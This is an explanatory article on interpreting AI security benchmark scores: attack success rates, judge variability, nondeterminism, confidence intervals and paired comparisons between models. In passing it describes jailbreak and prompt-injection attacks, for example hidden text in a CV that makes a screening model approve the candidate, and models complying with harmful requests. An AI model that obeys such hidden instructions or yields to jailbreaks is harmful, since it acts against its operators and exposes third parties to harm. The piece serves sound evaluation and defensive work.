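# How far AI security benchmark scores can guide the choice of a model

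## What does a security score measure, and what does a buyer want to know?

Large language models are programs that write text, and increasingly take actions, in response to written instructions. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. Attackers look for inputs that get around this training or cause a model to harm the organisation running it. An AI security benchmark is a standard set of such attacks. A tester runs the set against a model and reports how often the attacks worked, usually as a percentage. Companies and public bodies can consult these scores before they choose a model.

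In late 2026, security scores come from security companies, evaluation firms, a non-profit and the developers themselves. Cisco, which sells network and security products, runs an LLM Security leaderboard and publishes studies such as Conley and Chang's *Proprietary Problems* (2026). Gray Swan, another security company, publishes its results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Among firms whose business is comparing models, Artificial Analysis released a Safety Index on December 1 with *Toward a safer future* (2026), and Arena released its first agent safety leaderboard two days later, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). The non-profit FAR.AI had launched its own ranking in July with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Developers also report on their own models, often after outside tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External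 Safety Testing* (2025) lists Gray Swan, FAR.AI and government institutes in the United States and Britain among the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. Gray Swan and FAR.AI have therefore tested for a developer whose models they also rank. Buyers may want to know this, though it does not prove bias.

### One test item, from goal to total

A security score is a count of many individual verdicts. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) gives a convenient example of the procedure. Newer tests still follow much the same steps, although the benchmark is old and Stanford AIMS's catalogue entry for it, *HarmBench*, marks it as saturated. Saturation usually means that current models do too well on a test for it to tell them apart.

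The item begins with a harmful goal. One example in the paper is a request for a program that secretly records what someone types. An attack method turns this goal into an attack prompt. The simplest method sends the goal unchanged. Others rewrite it by hand or with a second model, or use a program to search for a wording that works.

The target model, whose resistance to attack the tester wants to measure, receives the prompt and writes a reply. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of replies at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also had each model always choose its most probable next token, so that the same prompt should produce the same reply each time.

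A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a simple program or another language model. For most goals, Mazeika and colleagues used a language model they had trained for the job, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The attack succeeds if the target carried out the request or clearly tried to. A keystroke recorder full of bugs still scores 1, because the researchers wanted to measure a model's safety training separately from its programming skill. For goals that involve copyrighted material, however, the reply has to contain the protected text itself.

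The verdict goes into the total. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successes, and resistance is its complement:

ASR = successful attacks ÷ attempts

resistance = 1 − ASR

Conley and Chang, for instance, sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 2.19%, or 44 successful attacks, which equals a resistance of 97.81%. Some publishers report ASR and others report resistance. They also code individual results differently. In Conley and Chang's data a 1 means that the model resisted the attack, while in HarmBench it means that the attack worked. Before comparing two tables, a buyer should check whether a high score is good or bad in each.

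When the verdicts are added up, a buggy script counts as much as a working one. Some testers therefore grade failures by severity and report a critical rate, the share of test cases that end in the most severe grade. Testers also commonly group attacks by method or harmful goal into attack categories. They may then combine the results from several categories or tests into a single number, called a composite score.

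### Harmful content and breaches of the buyer's own system

In the simplest safety tests, the tester asks for harmful help directly. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) includes items such as a one-line question about how to make a bomb. A refusal counts as safe, and a reply that starts to give the steps counts as unsafe. When the plain question fails, an attacker can try a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

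In prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, hides text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. According to David C, the weakness is hard to remove because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data; it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

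The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" overlap. Blue41's *prompt injection 101* describes jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method, which an attacker can use for jailbreaking or for other ends, such as leaking confidential data. Testers also use the terms differently. Conley and Chang classify some manipulative instructions that arrive directly in the prompt as "direct prompt injection", so two scores with "prompt injection" in their titles may cover different attacks.

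For a buyer, the larger difference between a jailbreak and a prompt injection is the damage. A successful jailbreak usually produces harmful content that the user wanted. The harm falls mainly on third parties, though the company whose chatbot supplied the content also faces embarrassment and perhaps legal trouble. A successful prompt injection can breach the buyer's own system. If the model has tools, which are programs that let it send e-mail, query a database or make a payment, the attacker may be able to use them with the buyer's permissions. According to David C, the damage could be as bad as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

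Many well-known scores cover only the first kind of damage. The goals in HarmBench are things a model should decline to produce, in seven subject groups that include cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. A hospital learns very little from a low ASR on that test about whether a hostile e-mail could make its assistant forward patient records.

Attacks also differ in the length of the conversation and in whether the attacker adapts to the target. A single-turn attack consists of one message and one reply. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker continues the conversation, for example by rewording a request that the model has refused. An attack is adaptive if the attacker changes it in response to the target's behavior instead of working through a fixed list. A single-turn attack can be adaptive, as when a program revises one message hundreds of times based on the target's responses, and a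 multi-turn attack that follows a script is not adaptive.

### What happened, what would happen, and which model is safer

In the same single-turn test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an ASR of 2.74%, or 55 successes in 2,006 attempts, compared with 44 successes for Claude Opus 4.5. (Newer releases have since overtaken both models.) Two steps are needed to get from these figures to the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.5 is the safer model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses an imagined medical trial to show what each step requires.

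Researchers randomly assign patients to a standard treatment or a new one. Three years later, 40% of the first group and 65% of the second are alive. The claim that more of these patients survived on the new treatment is descriptive and requires only accurate records. The claim that more patients would survive if doctors gave the new treatment to everyone with the disease is inferential. It requires enough patients to make chance an unlikely explanation, and the patients in the trial must resemble those outside it. The claim that the new treatment is better is evaluative, and even a perfect forecast of survival isn't enough to support it. Someone must also argue that three-year survival is the right measure of "better", since treatments have side effects and costs, and some patients can't get them. The comparison must also be like with like, so two-year survival on one treatment can't be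 set against three-year survival on the other.

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this mainly to claims that one attack method beats another, but it holds equally when two models are compared under the same attacks. The descriptive claim that 44 prompts succeeded against one model and 55 against the other is true of those prompts, those model settings and that judge.

The inferential claim is about the probability that an attack drawn from some wider set would succeed. Nobody observes that probability directly. The ASR is an estimate of it, and the quality of the estimate depends on how the tester picked the prompts. Conley and Chang say their team balanced breadth of coverage against prompts that were known to work often, and deliberately made some of the sensitive topics hard. They warn against reading the resulting rates as the frequency of such failures in the real world. It is therefore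 unclear which wider set the 2.19% represents. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to settle this in advance with a threat model, a statement of who attacks and with what goal, access and effort.

The evaluative claim that one model is safer also requires the measured probability to track the danger the buyer has in mind. A single-turn jailbreak rate may do so for a public chatbot, but it is a poor guide for the recruiter with the CVs. Raising a security score can also have side effects, most obviously the refusal of harmless requests. As Artificial Analysis points out, a useless model that refused everything would come first in a ranking based only on refusals of harmful requests.

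### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

Suppose an airport scale always reads two kilograms too heavy. A traveller weighs a 21 kg suitcase on it three times and gets 23 kg each time. The scale has excellent repeatability, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as the closeness of agreement between successive measurements of the same thing under the same conditions. A different clerk at another desk then weighs the suitcase on another scale from the same faulty batch and also gets 23 kg. The result is reproducible, because it stayed the same when the place, operator and equipment changed. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* uses this kind of change to distinguish reproducibility from repeatability. But the reading is not valid, because it is presented as the suitcase's weight and the suitcase weighs 21 kg.

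Repeatability is how closely a security test's results agree when the same team reruns it on the same model. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the team or the setup changes. Validity is whether the score measures what its publisher says it measures. A test can be highly repeatable and reproducible without being valid. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts a reply as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". The rule is so precise that any two laboratories would agree on every verdict, but the score would be unrelated to safety.

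How much an invalid reading matters depends on its use. A traveller who only wants to know which of two suitcases is heavier can rely on the faulty scale, since it adds two kilograms to both. But a traveller with a limit of 22 kg can be charged a surcharge for a suitcase that is within the limit. Benchmark scores are similar, though a test's error may well differ from one model to the next.

### The decisions a buyer faces

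A buyer who wants to rank several models needs scores from the same test, run in the same way on each model. Developers' own scores often don't meet that condition. FAR.AI observes that laboratories have usually compared a new model with its previous version, which can show improvement but not how the model compares with its competitors.

Rejecting a candidate is a different decision, because it depends on an absolute level. A buyer has to decide in advance how much of each kind of failure is too much. For a system with access to payments, the rate of critical failures may matter more than the overall attack success rate. Bad results are often more informative than good ones. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard for safeguards that governments could make a condition of public procurement. If a model falls short of it, attackers can break the model with techniques that competing models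 already withstand, but meeting the standard does not certify that a model is secure.

A buyer who has chosen a model must still decide which guardrails to add. A guardrail is a filter or rule outside the model that blocks harmful inputs, outputs or actions. To choose guardrails, the buyer needs results by attack category, because a composite score of 90 doesn't show whether the remaining weakness is to hidden instructions or to long conversations. The buyer also needs to know what was tested. Conley and Chang tested base models, without the content filters and other additions of a finished product, so their figures indicate how much a guardrail would still have to block.

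Finally, the model may change after the purchase. Mazeika and colleagues preferred not to use closed commercial models as judges because the companies that run them can alter them without warning, and a model that a buyer rents can change in the same way. The buyer can check for changes by running the old test on the new version. If the ASR goes from 4% to 6%, the buyer will want to know how much it might have moved even if the developer had changed nothing.

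## Does the same test give the same score twice?

A model's attack success rate (ASR) can go from 4% to 6% even when its developer has changed nothing. Four parts of a test can cause such a change. The target model picks its words partly at random. The computers that run it may do the same calculation slightly differently. In some tests, a second model writes new attacks each time. The judge may also score the same reply differently. How far the ASR moves depends on which of these the tester holds fixed.

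### Random choice of words

At each step, a language model scores every token it could write next. The program running the model turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures, two runs with different seeds (the numbers that start the random draw) can draw different tokens at any step, and everything that follows depends on the token drawn.

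*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often repeating a request changes the outcome of a safety test. Larsen sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures with five seeds each, giving 20 replies per request from each model. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Temperature accounts for some of this variation, but at a fixed temperature of 1, changing only the seed still changed the label for 13% to 24% of requests. These figures overstate how often a model went from refusing to complying fully, because they also count moves from refusal to partial help.

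Instability varied by topic. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Two tests of the same model can therefore differ in repeatability simply because they cover different topics. Larsen's models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the rates may be quite different for the large commercial models that many buyers consider.

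### Differences that remain at temperature zero

Larsen found that 5% to 12% of requests changed label across five runs even at temperature zero, a setting that removes random sampling from the model's output. HarmBench also used this setting. The judge caused some of these changes, including at least 9 of 81 for one model. Computer arithmetic probably explains many of the others.

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can matter. If a calculator that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the answer to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two fours first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds the answer to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token, with much finer rounding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a difference in the last digit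 can change which of two candidate tokens ranks first when their scores are nearly equal. The rest of the reply may then differ too.

The order of the additions can change because servers process requests in batches and choose a method of calculation that suits each batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) draws on work by He and Thinking Machines Lab to explain that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch. But customers don't control which batch a request ends up in, so other customers' traffic can affect the answer.

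*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small experiment in which batch size changed a model's reply even at temperature zero. The open model Qwen3-8B received one prompt, first alone and then in batches of various sizes. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the reply diverged from the original at the 58th token. In batches of 32 and 128, it matched the original. The experiment used only one prompt, so it can't be used to estimate how often such differences occur.

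Results can also depend on the hardware that runs the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. At temperature zero, results varied between combinations when the model used 16-bit numbers, but almost not at all when it used more precise 32-bit numbers. Testers can choose the 32-bit format on their own machines, but usually can't for a model they rent.

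Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, asked two rented models 20 harmless questions, ten times each, at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers avoided jailbreak prompts because the provider's terms ruled them out. A security score could be more stable than the wording of the answers, since two differently worded refusals both count as refusals.

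### New attacks and new verdicts

When a language model carries out an adaptive attack, a second run may contain quite different attacks from the first. Monteuuis and colleagues ran four automated attack methods against five open models, with five seeds for each. For most combinations of attack, target and judge, the attack success rate (ASR) differed by no more than 20 percentage points between seeds, but in one group the spread reached 50 points. The researchers attribute this partly to an evaluation set of only ten prompts, in which one changed verdict moves the ASR by ten points. However, their appendix lists 1,000 prompts, so the true sample size is unclear. The ranking of the attack methods by success stayed the same.

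A tester can remove this variation by saving the attacks from the first run and replaying them. This is a good way to check whether the target's replies are stable, but it turns an adaptive attack into a fixed list. A new version of the model may resist all the saved attacks and still fail against an attacker who can revise them.

A language model used as the judge can add its own variation to the score. Monteuuis and colleagues give an example of ten replies, seven clearly harmful and three borderline. If the judge's verdict on each borderline reply is a coin toss, the attack success rate (ASR) can be anything from 70% to 100% for the same replies. In their experiments, they asked the judge for up to ten verdicts on each attack and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful". With the judge at temperature zero, ten verdicts gave the same ASR as one. At temperature 1, the ASR of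 one attack method under the ten-verdict rule was 32%, compared with 86% at temperature zero.

Other judges are much steadier. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MTMCS-Bench*, tested how safely models handle conversations about images. They saved the replies of five models and had the same judge, GPT-5-mini, score them three times on a scale from 1 to 5. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, was between 0.003 and 0.066 points.

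These figures measure only how much the judge varies, because it scored the same replies each time. The scores might have moved more if the researchers had asked the models for new replies. The figures also describe averages over many conversations, where a rise in one reply's score can cancel a fall in another's. Even a consistent judge may repeat the same mistakes, for instance because of how its instructions are worded.

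### A large spread and a small one

Two studies from 2026 repeated whole test runs, in which the target and the judge could both vary. Scores varied widely in one study and only slightly in the other. Neither examined a security test, but comparing them helps explain what makes a score stable.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) audited LiveMCPBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks with software tools. They ran the same 95 tasks 23 times with the same model and setup. The model passed 55 tasks (57.9%) in the worst run and 73 (76.8%) in the best, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The 18.9-point range is partly due to the large number of runs, because more runs give more chances of an extreme result. Even so, a typical run was several points away from the average, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring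 models on a leaderboard.

The scoring method probably contributed to this. In every run, a language model writes a new list of criteria for each task, and the judge grades the work against that list. The same work can therefore pass under one list and fail under another. The model under test also worked differently from run to run. Vaghasiya and colleagues point out that their figures combine the two effects. Separating them would require grading the same saved work repeatedly, as Liu and colleagues did.

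*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested programming assistants on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a mildly rude simulated user, making 32 cases in all. Over five runs, one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 had an average overall score of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94.

Much of this apparent stability comes from the scoring method, which averages six components. One is the share of cases that pass formal checks, such as running the software's own tests, and the other five are ratings by a judge. If one of the 32 cases goes from pass to fail, the pass rate falls by 3.1 points, but the overall score falls by only about half a point because the pass rate is a sixth of it. The judge's ratings also allow partial credit, so a slightly worse performance can lose some credit rather than all of it. LiveMCPBench's score is just the share of tasks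 passed, with no other components and no partial credit.

A buyer can't use either standard deviation as a margin of error for an ASR, because neither test includes an attacker and an ASR near 2% has less room to move than a score near 70%, at least in percentage points. But security scores can have the same problem that an average of several components looks steady while one of them changes a good deal.

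### The same total with different failures

Individual results can change even when the total stays exactly the same. In this invented example, a tester runs five attacks three times against an unchanged model:

| Attack | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| B | succeeds | fails | fails |
| C | fails | succeeds | fails |
| D | fails | fails | succeeds |
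| E | fails | fails | fails |
| ASR | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the same in every run, but only A and E give the same result every time. Similarly, in AgentLens, 15 of the 32 cases passed the formal checks in all five runs, one failed in all five, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

This may not matter much to a buyer who only wants to compare the overall resistance of two models, but it matters a lot to someone who needs a fix to work. Suppose a developer sees the results of run 1 and adds a rule to stop attack B. If B fails in the next run, the rule will seem to have worked, even though B also failed in runs 2 and 3 of the table without the rule. Attack C may also look like a new weakness that the rule created.

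To find out whether the rule works, the developer has to try B many times without the rule and many times with it. If an attack works in one attempt out of three, a single retest will miss it two times out of three. The chance that ten independent retests all miss it is less than 2%. A buyer who has reported a failure to a supplier should therefore ask whether the attack still worked and how many times the supplier retried it.

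### Trying the same prompt many times

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, turned this kind of repetition into a test method, APST. Broadwater gave four models about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories of an existing safety benchmark. Each model answered every prompt three times in a short test and 100 times in a long one, both at temperature zero.

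Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored almost the same in the short test, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. But in the long test, Gemma failed in 19.5% of its replies, about two and a half times GPT-OSS's rate of 7.8%.

The extra attempts can't fully explain the difference, because more attempts measure an average failure rate more precisely but don't tend to raise it. The scoring rules also differed. A reply that neither clearly refused nor gave harmful help received half a point in the short test but counted as a failure in the long one. Applying the half-point rule to the long test's replies gives Gemma a score of about 0.88. That is still far below 0.978, so something else in the scoring or setup probably differed as well.

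The long test is still good evidence that Gemma was less safe than GPT-OSS on these prompts. Gemma had the higher failure rate under all three definitions of failure that Broadwater tried. When only harmful replies counted, the rates were 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were garbled text, which is rarely a security problem. Its failure rate also fell to about 3% at a temperature of 0.8, so a result at temperature zero may not hold for a product that uses another setting.

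Monteuuis and colleagues studied how reliably attacks succeed when repeated, after one jailbreak prompt worked in only five of ten attempts on the model they had generated it for, although the attack method had a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 80%. In their experiments, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 points when an attack needed ten "harmful" verdicts, instead of one, to count as a success. The ASR of the best-performing method fell from 96% to 80%. The decline disappeared when the judge's temperature was zero, so it mainly reflects inconsistent verdicts from the judge and doesn't show how often the target models changed their replies.

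The researchers call scores from a single verdict inflated. That is a fair criticism of a paper that promotes a new attack, but it can mislead a buyer, because a real attacker who can try again needs only one success. If a jailbreak works half the time and each attempt is independent, it has about a 0.1% chance of working in all ten of ten attempts and a 99.9% chance of working at least once. Both figures describe the same weakness, so a publisher has to state which rule its ASR follows.

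### What a rerun needs

Published scores often come without the information another team would need to repeat the test. Researchers have also paid little attention to whether scores stay stable from run to run. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys on jailbreaks covered this.

Small choices in the setup can move a score as much as chance does. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack against the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several reasonable ways, varying the template that formats the conversation, the filter on characters the attack could use, and the precision of the model's numbers. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, it was 47%. A second team that had to guess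 the setup could therefore get a very different score.

For a rerun to be possible, a publisher should keep the following fixed and disclose them with the score:

- The exact version of the target model, and who hosted it. In the AgentLens results, GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 on the researchers' own machines but scored 60.6 through an outside hosting service.
- The target's settings, including temperature, seed, maximum reply length, system message and conversation template. If the tester ran the model on its own hardware, the processor type, batch size and number precision belong here too.
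- The prompts. A publisher may have good reason to keep working attacks secret. It can still state how many there are in each attack category and keep an unchanged copy for its own reruns.
- The attacker. If a model wrote the attacks, other testers need its version, instructions and temperature, and the number of attempts it could make. They also need to know whether later runs reused the saved attacks.
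- The judge, with its version, instructions and temperature, the number of verdicts per reply and the rule for combining them.
- The number of runs and the result of each one, so that readers can see the spread. A publisher that reports only its best run gives a flattering picture.
- The dates of the runs, in case a hosted model has changed since.

The right number of repetitions varies. For the model that Larsen studied most closely, a single reply agreed with the result of many replies 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one reply per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 replies per prompt. Cost needn't be an obstacle for short prompts and cheap models. Broadwater calculated that 50 replies to each of 225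 prompts cost about $0.95 per model, including the judge, compared with $0.06 for three replies to each. Long conversations and tests with an attacker model cost more.

With a rented model, the publisher can't control the batches or the hardware, but it can run the test several times on different days, before the developer releases a new version, and record how much the ASR varies. A buyer who later sees the ASR go from 4% to 6% can compare that change with the variation between those runs.

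## How large must a difference be before it means anything?

A buyer can compare a change from 4% to 6% with the variation between earlier runs to see whether the model now behaves differently on the attacks in the test. Most buyers also care about similar attacks that are not in the test. The uncertainty about those attacks depends on the number of attacks tested as well as the number of runs, so the variation between runs understates it.

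### The half-width of a success rate

Suppose the attacks in a test are a random draw from a much larger set of similar attacks. Another draw would give a somewhat different attack success rate (ASR). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how testers of language models can use standard statistics to measure this uncertainty. If p is the observed ASR and n is the number of attacks, then

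95% half-width = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed ASR and the ASR for the whole set. The observed ASR plus or minus the half-width gives a 95% confidence interval. If many testers each drew their own attacks and calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the ASR for the whole set.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 2.19% on 2,006 prompts, so the half-width is about 0.6 percentage points and the interval runs from 1.6% to 2.8%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many prompts, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts. The interval accounts only for chance, not for a biased judge or an unrepresentative choice of prompts.

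The formula is unreliable when a test is small. In the multi-turn test by Conley and Chang, most combinations of model and harm category contain only five attacks. The table compares the normal formula with the Wilson interval, which includes every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising.

| Successes in five attacks | Normal formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% |
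| 1 | −15% to 55% | 4% to 62% |
| 2 | −3% to 83% | 12% to 77% |

With five attempts, the normal formula gives an invalid interval for every possible result. It implies certainty after zero or five successes, allows negative success rates after one or two, and allows rates above 100% after three or four. The Wilson intervals are valid but so wide that they rule out very little. Conley and Chang themselves call these cells too thin for stable conclusions about individual models.

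The problem is milder on larger tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true success rates. With 100 items, 95% intervals from the normal formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which are as easy to compute and no worse on large tests.

A half-width also has to be calculated for the group of attacks it is used to judge. Conley and Chang suggest holding back a new release if the ASR for one of the most successful attack procedures or content types rises by more than 3 points. They chose 3 because the largest half-width for any model in their single-turn test was 2.11 points across all 2,006 prompts. For a group of 200 prompts with an ASR of 25%, the half-width would be 6 points, so a rise of 3 points could easily be chance.

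### More attacks or more runs

A tester who can afford 1,000 attempts could send 1,000 different attacks once each, or 100 attacks ten times each. Miller's analysis shows how to compare these plans. For N items run k times each,

variance of the ASR = (spread between items) / N + (average within-item variance) / (N × k)

The variance is the square of the standard error. Some attacks work more often than others, and the spread between items is the variance of their individual success rates. The within-item variance arises because the same attack can work in one run and fail in the next. It equals q(1 − q) for an attack that works with probability q.

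Suppose that 10 of 100 attacks work half the time and the other 90 never work. The expected ASR is 5%. The average within-item variance is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and the spread between items is 0.025 − 0.05² = 0.0225. The formula then gives these results, in percentage points:

| Runs per attack | Standard deviation between reruns | Standard error for the wider set of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
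| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 |

Running each attack ten times makes the score about three times as repeatable but reduces the error in estimating the score on the wider set of attacks by only a quarter. A tester who reported 0.5 points as the margin of error would be badly overconfident. Sending 1,000 different attacks once each would take the same number of attempts and reduce the standard error to 0.7 points.

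Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this problem. Suppose five of the ten uncertain attacks then always work and the other five never do. Reruns now give identical scores, but the standard error for the wider set is still 2.2 points, because all the variation is now between attacks. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. Lowering it can also change the average score.

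NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The error is larger for the wider set, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set. A buyer who expects attackers to use prompts that aren't in the benchmark needs the error for the wider set.

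Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises Terminal-Bench, a 2026 test of AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals only on variation between runs and not on the choice of questions. Wang also found that, when two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually contributes more to the error than the choice of questions does, so averaging several runs can greatly reduce the error. However, all of Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct, and the balance may be different in security tests, where many prompts get a refusal every time.

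### Two models, the same attacks

If two models face separate sets of attacks, one may get an easier set. The half-width of the difference is then √(a² + b²), where a and b are the half-widths of the two scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2.19% and GPT-5.4 scored 2.74%, a difference of 0.55 points. The half-width of that difference is 0.96 points, well above the difference itself. A tester would need more than 12,000 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.55 points.

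A paired comparison can do better. The tester gives both models the same attacks and subtracts their results attack by attack. Attacks that both models resist, or that both fail to resist, cancel out. Only the attacks that succeed against one model and not the other count towards the difference. If Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 received the same 2,006 prompts, the result depends on how many of their 44 and 55 successful attacks were the same:

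| Successful against both | Against Claude only | Against GPT only | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 55 | 0.55 ± 0.97 |
| 22 | 22 | 33 | 0.55 ± 0.72 |
| 44 | 0 | 11 | 0.55 ± 0.32 |

In the last row, every attack that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded against GPT-5.4, as did 11 others. If each of those 11 attacks had been equally likely to succeed against either model, the chance of all 11 succeeding only against the same model would be about 0.1%. In the other two rows, the difference could easily be luck. Each model's ASR is the same in all three rows, so a buyer can't tell from the ASRs which row applies. To find out, the buyer would need the publisher to release the result for each prompt.

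The same items are often hard for different models, so pairing usually helps. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half of them must differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

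Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. Under fairly typical assumptions, a paired test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Security tests often contain many versions of the same request, which are not independent of each other.

### Near-identical prompts

A tester can take one harmful request and reword it, translate it or put it into several standard attack templates. If a model resists one version, it will probably resist many of the others, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

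Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Miller recommends using a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly results within a cluster move together. The term has no effect if those results are unrelated, and it makes each cluster count as a single observation if they always agree. For clusters of equal size m with an average correlation r between their members, the variance grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)r.

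Conley and Chang's formula treats every prompt as independent, but their prompts share manipulation templates, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report. The published totals aren't enough to calculate how much larger. Suppose, for example, that the 2,006 prompts consisted of about 200 requests in ten versions each. If results within each group had a correlation of 0.2, the half-width of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 would grow from 0.6 to 1.1 points. If all versions of a request always succeeded or failed together, the half-width would be 2.0 points.

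Clustering can make the standard error much larger. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller calculated an ordinary standard error of 0.44 points and a clustered one of 1.34, about three times as large. On a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in ten languages, clustering nearly doubled the standard error.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, however, intervals based on the clustered formula were still too narrow when a test had few items. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals of the right width at every test size they tried.

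### How testers apply the advice

Many testers still publish scores without any measure of uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Official guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends using a diverse set of items and calculating how many a test needs, but it excludes attack testing and the interpretation of results.

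An evaluation outside security illustrates Miller's advice. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared a system that answers questions about Korean policy reports with a simpler one. They ran both systems three times on the same 100 questions and analysed the paired differences question by question. On a scale from 0 to 2, their system scored 0.226 points higher for completeness, with a 95% interval from 0.115 to 0.344. It also scored 0.060 points higher for correctness, but the interval ran from −0.080 to 0.200, and the system fell behind when a different language model wrote the answers. The researchers therefore claim better completeness but not better correctness, although the averages alone would have suggested both.

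### When no attack succeeds

Suppose a supplier commissions a test that runs 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeds. The normal formula gives a half-width of zero, which is clearly wrong. It is better to find the highest true success rate that could still plausibly produce no successes. If n attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n.

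With 720 independent attempts, the limit is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario may give nearly the same result. If each scenario either always works or never works, the nine extra runs add no information, so the test has only 72 independent observations and the limit rises to about 4%.

The results can't show which limit is closer to the truth, because a tester normally estimates how similar reruns are by checking whether successes bunch together in a few scenarios, and here there were no successes. Without other evidence that reruns of similar attacks vary, a careful buyer should use the 4% limit. Even that limit applies only to scenarios like those in the test.

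Published zeros often omit such details. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic and Google instead counted tasks, and a task counted as a success if any attempt at it succeeded. Anthropic allowed up to 30 attempts per task, and Google's Gemini report used 5 to 30, depending on the task. These counts can't all serve as n in the same formula. A reported 0% may not even mean zero successes, since ten successes in 2,006 attempts also round to 0%.

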